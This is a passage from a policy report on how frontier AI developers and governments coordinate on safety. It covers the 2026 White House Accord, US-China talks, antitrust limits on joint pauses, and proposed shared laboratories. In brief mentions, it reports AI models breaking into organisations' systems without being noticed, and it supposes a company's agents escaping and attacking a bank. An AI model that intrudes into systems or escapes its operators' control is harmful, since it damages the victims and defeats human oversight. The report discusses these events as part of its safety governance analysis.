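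Other reports suggest that OpenAI, at least, has discussed slowing development. Mint's *Sam Altman hints at AI pact with Amodei, Elon Musk, Hassabis* reports that Altman told employees the company was considering slowing its most advanced work and might coordinate a pause with other developers. Asked why he didn't sit down with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to make a joint plan, he replied, "I think that will happen." Lehane's account isn't enough to establish what the companies discussed in private, because they have a legal reason to say their talks are only about safety.

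When the talks became public, the companies had published no joint text on the talks' scope, length or aims, according to Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. They also hadn't said whether they would exchange test results or accept binding rules. Altman reportedly told staff that a standards body would have to be set up without the American government leading it. This might be quicker than waiting for Washington, but a body without government backing would have the same weakness as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

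### The White House Accord

The US government's own arrangements were all voluntary. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. He had revoked Biden's order on AI safety 17 months earlier (PPC Land, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the new order, according to Fortune (2026).

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems that surpass humans. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

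The document is one page long, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
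- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law.

The Accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". A signatory's duties don't depend on what the others do, so the Accord is more like six separate promises than a deal in which each company holds back because the others do. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* (IANS) reports that on the day of the signing, Trump described AI as a contest with a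 winner, a loser and probably no second place.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish what their auditors find, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If Google's auditor finds a serious fault, Google's board hears about it, but nobody has to tell OpenAI. OpenAI may not learn of a good result either, and couldn't easily compare it with its own. The Accord could therefore make every signatory safer without giving any of them more reason to trust the others. INPO avoided this problem through common inspections and shared ratings.

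Without published audits, outsiders would have to rely on accidents to learn of failures, and accidents can go unnoticed. PYMNTS reports that some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into never noticed the intrusions. It also reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. This demand was firmer than those the US government made of AI developers.

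*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The Accord's best feature is its speed, since Congress could hardly have passed a law in 17 days, and companies can revise a voluntary standard as their models change.

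On 3 December the administration met the companies again and announced dates for their next steps (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The dates improve on the September text because they make broken promises easier to see. But a company can meet the auditing deadline by hiring an auditor, whatever the auditor later finds, and none of the milestones concerns how fast the company trains or releases models.

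### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the US and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. An earlier official meeting on AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024, ended without a joint statement.

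The White House didn't say what counts as an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it isn't clear what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese company's agents escaped and attacked an American bank, for example, the published terms wouldn't oblige Beijing to report it. A channel could still be valuable, because Beijing could use it to explain that the attack was an accident before Washington decided how to respond. That would make the race less likely to end in a war, but it wouldn't slow the race. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, was already warning that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

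In November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In November 2024, both governments did publish Biden and Xi's agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions but is harder to enforce. "Involved" could describe an officer who plans an attack or one who has two seconds to approve a machine's plan. Both sides would also be tempted to cheat, because waiting for a human to think slows decisions down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI in order to decide faster than its opponents.

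Both governments still publicly reject limits on AI development. Trump has said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" it, while conceding that "we have to be careful".

The United States is trying to slow China's AI without China's agreement by restricting its access to advanced chips, but the policy has wavered. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 it had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None of those chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department acted against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

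Chip controls could both help and hinder cooperation. They lengthen the American lead, which may give American companies more room to slow down, as Amodei argues. But they also give China a reason to treat calls to slow AI development as part of the same effort to keep it behind. Access to chips is one of the few things Beijing clearly wants that Washington could offer in return for restraint. Offering it would be risky, because the same chips could train frontier models.

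### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Lau and colleagues expect it to investigate AI companies and chip exports. The party hasn't decided who will lead on AI legislation, because some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel that would take work away from them.

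Trump could veto any bill, and overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, 259 House Democrats would need 31 Republicans to reach 290, and 56 Senate Democrats would need 11 to reach 67. A law he opposes will therefore need substantial support from his own party. Some Republicans are interested in legislation. Asianet Newsable reported that John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was negotiating a bill in September with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require developers of advanced AI to have safeguards and give the government a role in testing. OpenAI said it was open to that bill and supported a House framework from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican.

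Since the election, Trahan has been rewriting her bill, the FRONTIER Act, and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting, leave stricter state laws in force, and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. The audits would help reveal how fast a company was moving, which is information any later pacing agreement would require, but they wouldn't set a limit. Some members of Congress want much stricter measures. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, for example, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

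Tighter chip controls may come sooner than any of this. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The ban would make it much harder for a president to offer those chips in a deal.

### The commitments compared

| Commitment | Parties | Depth | Verification | Penalty |
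|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15 American companies, later also Apple | Safety practice | Companies' own disclosures | None |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later also Amazon and Meta | Sharing safety information | No public checks | None announced |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies from several countries | Safety practice, with a promise to stop at limits each company sets | Each company judges itself | None |
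| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to February 2026 | Anthropic alone | Conditional limit on its own speed | Anthropic judged itself | Damage to its reputation |
| Pre-release review, June 2026 | US government and companies that volunteer | Safety practice | Government review | None for staying out |
| Pauses of summer 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Temporary halt to some training or testing | Companies' own statements | None |
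| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, by separate promises | Monitoring of safety practice | Evaluators inside the company, with disputed access | None |
| Three-company talks, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Discussion of safety standards | Nothing to verify yet | None |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies and Trump | Safety practice | An auditor for each company, with no duty to publish results | None |
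| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | American and Chinese governments | Exchange of information | None announced | None announced |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Limit on military use, unwritten | None announced | None announced |

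## Competition law and agreements between AI companies

The more an agreement between AI companies would slow the race to develop AI, the more likely it is to break competition law. The law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and companies do that when they promise each other to develop AI more slowly, whatever their reasons.

### Why going slower can look like restricting output

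Suppose the only three cement companies in a region each cut production by a fifth. Buyers compete for the remaining cement, the price rises, and each company's profits may rise even though it sells less. No company would cut production alone, because its customers would go to the other two.

Suppose three AI developers agree to delay their next models by six months. Each had planned to spend $2 billion on training, mainly to keep its customers from leaving for the other two. If all three wait, each postpones the expense and keeps its customers, who go on paying for older models. Companies that cared nothing about safety could want the same deal, so a judge can't tell from its terms whether the developers wanted to prevent a disaster or protect their profits.

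The features that make a pause credible also increase its legal risk. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties for defection would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Members of price-fixing cartels also monitor each other and punish those who cheat.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

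Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in its analysis of pacing agreements.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or *per se*, without asking whether they had a good purpose. These usually include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements case by case under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants then have to show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same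 benefit.

Felstead thinks a court might condemn a formal pausing agreement outright. The companies could reply that judges have little experience with such agreements, or that some products can't exist unless competitors agree on rules. The Supreme Court accepted the second argument in 1984. It applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sport needs common rules, but still ruled against the college association.

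Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In the 1970s a society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Defendants can argue that their agreement improves competition, but not that competition itself is too dangerous for their industry. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because a catastrophe would hurt many people who never dealt with them.

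A company that pauses for its own reasons doesn't violate Section 1, because it hasn't made an agreement. A conditional promise is riskier. Players in an assurance game need to tell each other "I will hold back if you do", which comes close to proposing an agreement. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, charged the truck rental company U-Haul with inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. Anthropic said publicly in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. Asking the government for a rule is much safer, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even for laws that would reduce competition.

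OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a project close to AGI and to help that project. The promise to stop competing might count as a decision by OpenAI alone. But the other project would presumably have to accept OpenAI's help, and Felstead argues that the resulting deal could be an illegal agreement to restrict output.

Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses, and they can collect all of it from any one of the companies involved. If a joint pause cost customers $1 billion, each participant could owe $3 billion. For the worst violations, the Justice Department can also seek prison sentences of up to ten years, though it usually reserves prosecution for deliberate cartels. State attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of an agreement. In November 2026 Democrats won the attorney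 general's office in five more states, including Texas, according to Lau and colleagues, so companies can't assume that the states will follow the Trump administration's view.

### The European Union's counterpart

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It lists limits on "technical development" as an example, so it covers an agreement to cap AI progress more explicitly than the Sherman Act does. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

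European law also allows exceptions, even for some agreements that American courts would condemn outright. The companies must show that their agreement improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place.

In 1999 the European Commission allowed the manufacturers of most of Europe's washing machines to stop making the least efficient models. Customers would lose some cheap machines but save on electricity, and everyone would benefit from less pollution. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. A common minimum standard for AI safety looks more like the washing machine agreement. A cap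 on capabilities is harder to classify. It would limit technical progress, as the car makers' agreement did, but for the sake of safety, so the companies would have to persuade the Commission that slower development counts as progress.

An American waiver wouldn't settle this question, because the Commission can act against foreign companies whose agreement affects the European market.

### Routes that already exist

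The National Cooperative Research and Production Act began as the 1984 law that reduced the antitrust risks of joint research before American chipmakers founded SEMATECH. Congress has since extended it to production and standards. It covers research, testing, prototypes and the exchange of research information. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, they owe a successful plaintiff only its actual losses. In the example above, damages would fall from $3 billion to $1 billion. This limit applies only to what the notice describes, and the government publishes a summary of the notice, so companies can't use it to protect a secret arrangement.

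The Act would probably protect a joint project to design safety tests. But it excludes agreements that restrict the partners' sales or, in most cases, their other research, so it wouldn't protect an agreement to pause. Its limit on damages for standards bodies usually doesn't cover the competing companies that take part in them.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review of a plan. The department may reply that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it might, or that it won't take a position. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter reduces the risk of a federal case, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or states, and the department can change its position. These reviews often take months, although in 2020 the two agencies promised answers within a week for urgent pandemic projects.

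In a 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats, the two agencies said that properly designed exchanges were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to an analysis republished by Mondaq, the statement covers technical details such as signs of an attack and defenses against it, but not prices, output, customers or business plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further by exempting such exchanges from antitrust law. Congress wrote the act to last ten years, so the exemption depends on renewals. Neither the statement nor the act allows companies to agree on how fast to develop AI.

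Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act offer stronger protection. If the president finds a threat to national defence, the government can bring competitors together to deal with it. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, and officials supervise the meetings. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used such an agreement in 2020 to let competing companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

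A pacing agreement would be an unusual use of this power, which governments have mostly used to increase supplies or direct them where they were needed. But the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a government worried about AI agents attacking power grids might try to use it this way. The government would first have to want a slowdown, and Trump has said he opposes anything that would stifle AI.

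The clearest protection is a law that requires every company to do the same thing. If Congress required developers to stop when a model reached a defined level of danger, they would not need an agreement among themselves. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked Congress to let the government halt the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk. The European Union already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce serious risks.

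Informal encouragement from officials gives much less protection. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that the government had known about and approved of their plan to support prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Under the White House Accord, companies meet regularly to develop standards. If they also discussed release dates at those meetings, the president's approval wouldn't protect them.

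### The guidelines withdrawn in 2024

Companies also lost the general guidelines that the Justice Department and FTC had issued in 2000 on how they would judge cooperation between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for cooperation that was very unlikely to do harm. One covered partners whose combined market share was no more than 20 percent, and another covered joint research when at least three independent research efforts could take its place.

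The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reports that they argued the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected how Sherman Act law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several commenters asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety.

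Restoring the old text wouldn't help much. Together, the leading AI companies hold more of the market than the 20 percent limit allows, and Felstead thinks the research zone wouldn't help them either. New guidelines could instead list kinds of safety work that the agencies would weigh case by case. Like business reviews, the guidelines wouldn't prevent private lawsuits, although judges might find them persuasive.

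### Five agreements in order of legal risk

Suppose three leading American developers, A, B and C, consider five agreements, each of which restricts them more than the last.

| Agreement | Legal risk in the United States | Most suitable route |
|---|---|---|
| Tell each other about a security flaw | Low | The 2014 statement, and the 2015 exemption if the flaw counts as a cyber threat |
| Use the same safety tests | Fairly low | The research-cooperation Act |
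| Hold back any model that fails a test | Uncertain | A business review, or a government rule |
| Cap the computing power used in a training run | High | A law, or possibly a Defense Production Act agreement |
| Stop development together | Highest | A law, or possibly a Defense Production Act agreement |

Suppose company A finds a way to make its chatbot ignore safety rules, and warns companies B and C that theirs may have the same weakness. This helps all three protect their customers and doesn't limit what they sell. A should leave out anything the others don't need, such as the planned release date of its next model.

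The companies then design a test of whether a model can break into a protected computer network. If B's model does badly, B alone still decides whether to release it, so the companies are still competing. The main risk is that the test will favour their products over those of smaller rivals.

Under the third agreement, B promises to hold back a model whose break-in attempts succeed more than 20 percent of the time until B has fixed the problem. B has therefore agreed with its competitors on when it may sell a product. B could argue that the rule affects only dangerous models, leaves A and C free to release theirs, and ends as soon as B fixes the problem.

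Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a stricter version, in which one company's failed test also makes the others pause work on similar models. Instead of making promises to its rivals, each company could sign a separate contract with the same independent auditor. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but it might not be enough, because one company's failure would still stop work at the others.

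A cap on training runs would apply even to models that nobody considers dangerous, and it would restrict research as well as sales. A joint pause would restrict more, because it would stop all new development. But a two-month pause after an independent auditor has found a specific danger might still be easier to justify than a permanent cap based on a general fear of larger models.

The agreements with the lowest legal risk would do the least to slow a race. They could still make AI safer, but in Gan's model extra safety work achieves much less without a common rule on speed. Companies can do much of the safety work under existing law, but an agreement on speed would probably require government action.

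### The waiver dispute of 2026

In September, Amodei called for companies to coordinate on safety standards and limits to progress. He acknowledged the antitrust problem in a footnote, quoted by Holland & Knight, that suggests "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". OpenAI said that the companies' current talks didn't need a waiver. These positions are compatible if the talks are about safety standards and Amodei wants the waiver for an agreement on limits to progress.

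Reports differ on how broad an exemption the companies want. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for work on safety measures. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Shared tests are probably legal already, so a waiver for them would mostly add certainty, while a waiver for a slowdown would permit something that courts might otherwise condemn outright.

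Four current and former antitrust officials responded within about a week of Amodei's essay, and none supported an exemption. Ferguson was the most hostile: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that large companies might use both to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern, and his department was considering new guidance, possibly modeled on the 2014 cyber statement.

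Jonathan Kanter, who led the same division under President Biden, said that the law doesn't prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". He also said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws already cover "dangerous, unvetted or defective products".

Kanter and Khan are right that each company can be careful without its rivals' permission. But this doesn't resolve Amodei's concern that a careful company will fall behind. Laws against dangerous products could help by making carelessness expensive for every company, though they can deter a company only up to the amount it can pay.

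The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, consulted antitrust experts, who mostly agreed with the officials. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned that guidance should not let officials weigh safety against harm to competition, because the 1978 engineers' case arguably rules this out. The Chamber doesn't name the experts or say how many answered, so the result is only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

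Some senators had begun working on an antitrust exemption before Amodei's essay. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that they had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, and that further negotiations followed. The proposal is associated with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat.

In early December, it was unclear whether the exemption would survive. Congressional leaders had agreed to include three bills restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China but hadn't yet released the final text, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Even if the exemption survives, the word "narrow" suggests it may not cover a joint slowdown.

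### Whether legal doubt prevents useful cooperation

Felstead argues that companies may avoid even lawful cooperation because they could spend years in court before winning. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. He suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. They may also have wanted to protect trade secrets, so the example is weak evidence that the law held them back.

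Anthropic's behaviour is somewhat better evidence, because it asked the government for clearer rules in 2024, two years before the argument over pacing. A company's lawyers also have good reason to be cautious even if a lawsuit is unlikely to succeed. If a safety project saves a company $5 million but brings a 1 percent chance of paying $1 billion in damages, the expected damages are $10 million and the company will refuse, even though the public might have gained far more than $10 million from the project.

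Companies have cooperated despite the uncertainty. They founded the Frontier Model Forum, agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities and held talks on common standards. Felstead himself thinks that most joint testing and incident reporting would probably survive a legal challenge. Companies can test Woodward's offer by bringing him a detailed plan. If they never do, their antitrust concerns will start to look like an excuse for avoiding commitments they don't want to make.

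The case for clearer rules is therefore strongest for joint tests of unreleased models, where guidance or reduced damages might be enough. The main obstacle to a joint pause is the law itself, which official guidance can't change.

### Whether an exemption would protect the largest companies

PYMNTS reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worry that an exemption would strengthen the industry's largest companies. A few leading companies could design safety standards that they can easily meet and their rivals can't. If required tests cost $20 million, a company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue on them, while a company with $100 million in revenue would spend 20 percent.

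Companies have misused safety standards before. In 1971 an official of a company that made boiler safety devices used his position on an engineering society's committee to help produce a letter suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe. The company's salesmen showed the letter to customers. The competitor sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable.

Companies can also use cooperation on safety to avoid spending money. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of using a joint programme on exhaust pollution to delay pollution controls. The car makers settled without admitting guilt. AI companies that agreed to train fewer models could likewise save billions while telling the public they were being careful. The four consumers who sued Anthropic and its competitors in September make a similar charge, though they still have to prove that an agreement exists.

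Congress could write an exemption that guards against some of this. Felstead proposes amending the research-cooperation Act to allow limits on output only in response to a specific danger, through a transparent, temporary and reviewable process. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a narrower bill that would exempt sharing information and assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. The bill would let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Congress could also give smaller companies a vote on standards and keep prices, customers and sales plans out of the discussions.

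Expensive tests for every developer would favour the largest companies, but a cap on the largest training runs would restrict those companies first and might let smaller ones catch up, which answers part of Ferguson's objection. The largest companies would still keep their customers and computing power, and they might set the cap just above what they already planned. An exemption for agreements on the speed of development would therefore be safer if a public authority set the limit. But if that authority could impose the limit on every developer, most of the need for an exemption would disappear.

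## Designs for a shared AI development project

A joint project ends the race among its members, but its designers also have to decide what to do about developers outside it. Some proposals would stop these developers from training large models, and others would have the project compete with them.

### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban everywhere else

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an international laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would order cloud computing companies to refuse any other training run above 10²⁴ calculations. Member states would also keep a directory of advanced chips, and withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from states that did not join or broke the rules.

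That limit is low by today's standards. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, puts it at around the size of ChatGPT, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety required companies to report training runs only if they were at least a hundred times larger than this limit. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 400 trillion useful calculations a second in practice, so 1,000 of them would reach the limit in about 29 days. The ban would therefore cover many companies that are far from the frontier.

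The limit would also have to fall, because better algorithms let developers build the same model with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, then after three years 125 chips could do what takes 1,000 today, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller installations.

The ban would allow MAGIC to work slowly. Hausenloy and colleagues want it to begin with models no more capable than existing ones and to redesign them until it can prove they are safe. It would build more capable models only after that, and if it couldn't produce the proof, it would stop and wait. They expect safer designs to cost more or do less, so in an open market most customers would choose a rival's product. But nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe, so MAGIC might stay at its starting point for years, and members that joined for the economic benefits could lose patience.

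Those benefits would come in two stages. The laboratory would first produce scientific results such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. If it later built safe general-purpose systems, members would divide the income from them. Any state could join, though Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might lead.

They admit that wide membership conflicts with security. Their laboratory would be disconnected from the internet, its scientists would work in separate compartments under "lifestyle monitoring", and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. They suggest a neutral site such as Singapore. Many states could join the ban while only a few did the most advanced research, but the rest would then have to trust those few to report honestly what they had built.

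Miotti later proposed giving MAGIC more power over outside developers. Those working below the banned level but above a lower "danger threshold" would have to show that their systems were safe before building them. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", a tested procedure for halting training or withdrawing a model in an emergency, and regulators would hold drills to time it.

Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether governments would accept their proposal. Countries with no AI industry would gain a say and a share of the benefits while giving up little, but the United States would have to shut down its leading companies' most advanced work.

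### A laboratory run by the United States and China

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that banning advanced AI would sacrifice too many benefits. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools, but giving up frontier AI means losing new medicines and economic growth along with the weapons. They also think racing to build advanced AI is too dangerous, because a country that expects its rival to gain unbeatable AI weapons might attack before that happens.

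A model is software, so the leading country could give the other a copy at almost no cost. If both countries always had the same model, neither could use it to dominate the other. But a promise to share wouldn't be credible on its own, because a country could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one.

Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and making the result the best in the world. Both governments would put their AI spending into it. The merged laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions to suit each country's politics. Each country would also get roughly half of the computing power used to run AI models, since the best model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

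In theory, two countries have no reason to race if both get the same AI at the same moment. In RAND's model, coming first is then worth no more than coming second, so speeding up adds danger without any gain.

Splitting the computing power equally would be much harder than copying a model. According to Abecassis and colleagues, in October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100 chips and China had about 231,000. To equalise them, the United States would have to give China the use of the equivalent of 424,000 H100s, or 39 percent of its own capacity. The actual transfer might be smaller because the split wouldn't include chips used for training. But Congress is moving towards tighter limits on chip sales to China, so even a small transfer looks politically unlikely.

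The claim that simultaneous access would preserve the balance of power is also doubtful. Equal access to AI would remove whatever military advantage the United States now gets from its lead, and might then favour China, which has more factories to turn new designs into weapons. The joint laboratory could prevent the sudden, decisive advantage that Goldstein and Salib fear most and still leave one side stronger than before.

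The joint laboratory also does not fully solve the problem of secret models. A national programme hidden from the partner would have fewer chips and probably weaker researchers than the laboratory. But it would start with everything its country's scientists had learned at the laboratory, so it would need only a modest improvement to pull ahead.

### A coalition modelled on Intelsat

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have described a coalition to develop AGI, modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States dominated at first before sharing control more evenly. The United States would be a founder, and members would have weighted votes. Because the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing power, it is more likely to accept this than an equal split. Its partners would gain a vote on systems they would otherwise have to buy on American terms.

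The influence that vote gives a partner depends on the majority each decision requires. Suppose the United States has 52 percent of the votes. If every decision takes a simple majority, its partners can't change any outcome. If starting a larger training run takes two thirds, the United States needs the support of partners with almost 15 percent of the votes, so the partners can block the run together. But if stopping a run also takes two thirds, the United States can keep it going even if every partner objects. A coalition that cared about safety would require a larger majority to scale up training than to stop it.

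The United States needed its Intelsat partners' ground stations, and it needs some of its allies in AI too. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But Washington has already persuaded the Netherlands to restrict sales of those machines to China without giving the Dutch a vote on American AI, so it may see no reason to offer more for the same help.

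### The Blueprint for bridge powers

In a November 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues argue that bridge powers should build frontier AI together because each of them must now choose between relying on American or Chinese AI and going without it. A supplier can raise the price, copy their data or cut them off, but without the AI their economies and armed forces will fall behind.

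No single bridge power could easily pay for a way out. The memo projects the cost of the most expensive training run and computing cluster in each year:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

These figures are extrapolated from past growth rates of 2.4 times a year for training and 1.9 times a year for clusters, a method that Abecassis and colleagues warn is unreliable. The figures may well be too low. The memo cites a forecast by Amodei that training runs would cost $5 to $10 billion by 2026, and developers also go through many smaller experiments and failed attempts for each model they release.

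The memo compares these costs with more than €20 billion of EU commitments to computing infrastructure, roughly enough to buy one leading cluster at the 2028 price. Its forecast of five European "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips, now looks too early. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that the EU will choose the winning projects in early 2027 and expects them to operate within 18 months of signing contracts, so the first may not open until the second half of 2028.

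The memo's argument about talent is also weaker than it first appears. It finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes researchers born in Europe or Canada who have spent their careers at American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade them to leave. Abecassis and colleagues hope that good pay and a responsible project would attract them.

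The partnership would run a few central facilities. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff and receive licences in return. Appointed managers would make most decisions quickly, under the members' oversight. The partnership would try to catch up with less money by pursuing new methods instead of matching American spending.

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership whose main aim is sovereignty. They want it to develop AI responsibly, but also to "reach and then track or even surpass the AI frontier". They call for rapid action because latecomers will find it harder to catch up. A project that adopted this plan as written would have no commitment to slow down, even if the leaders did.

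### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. The French presidency's official communiqué, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes EFAI as a public-private initiative to advance "sovereign" European AI research.

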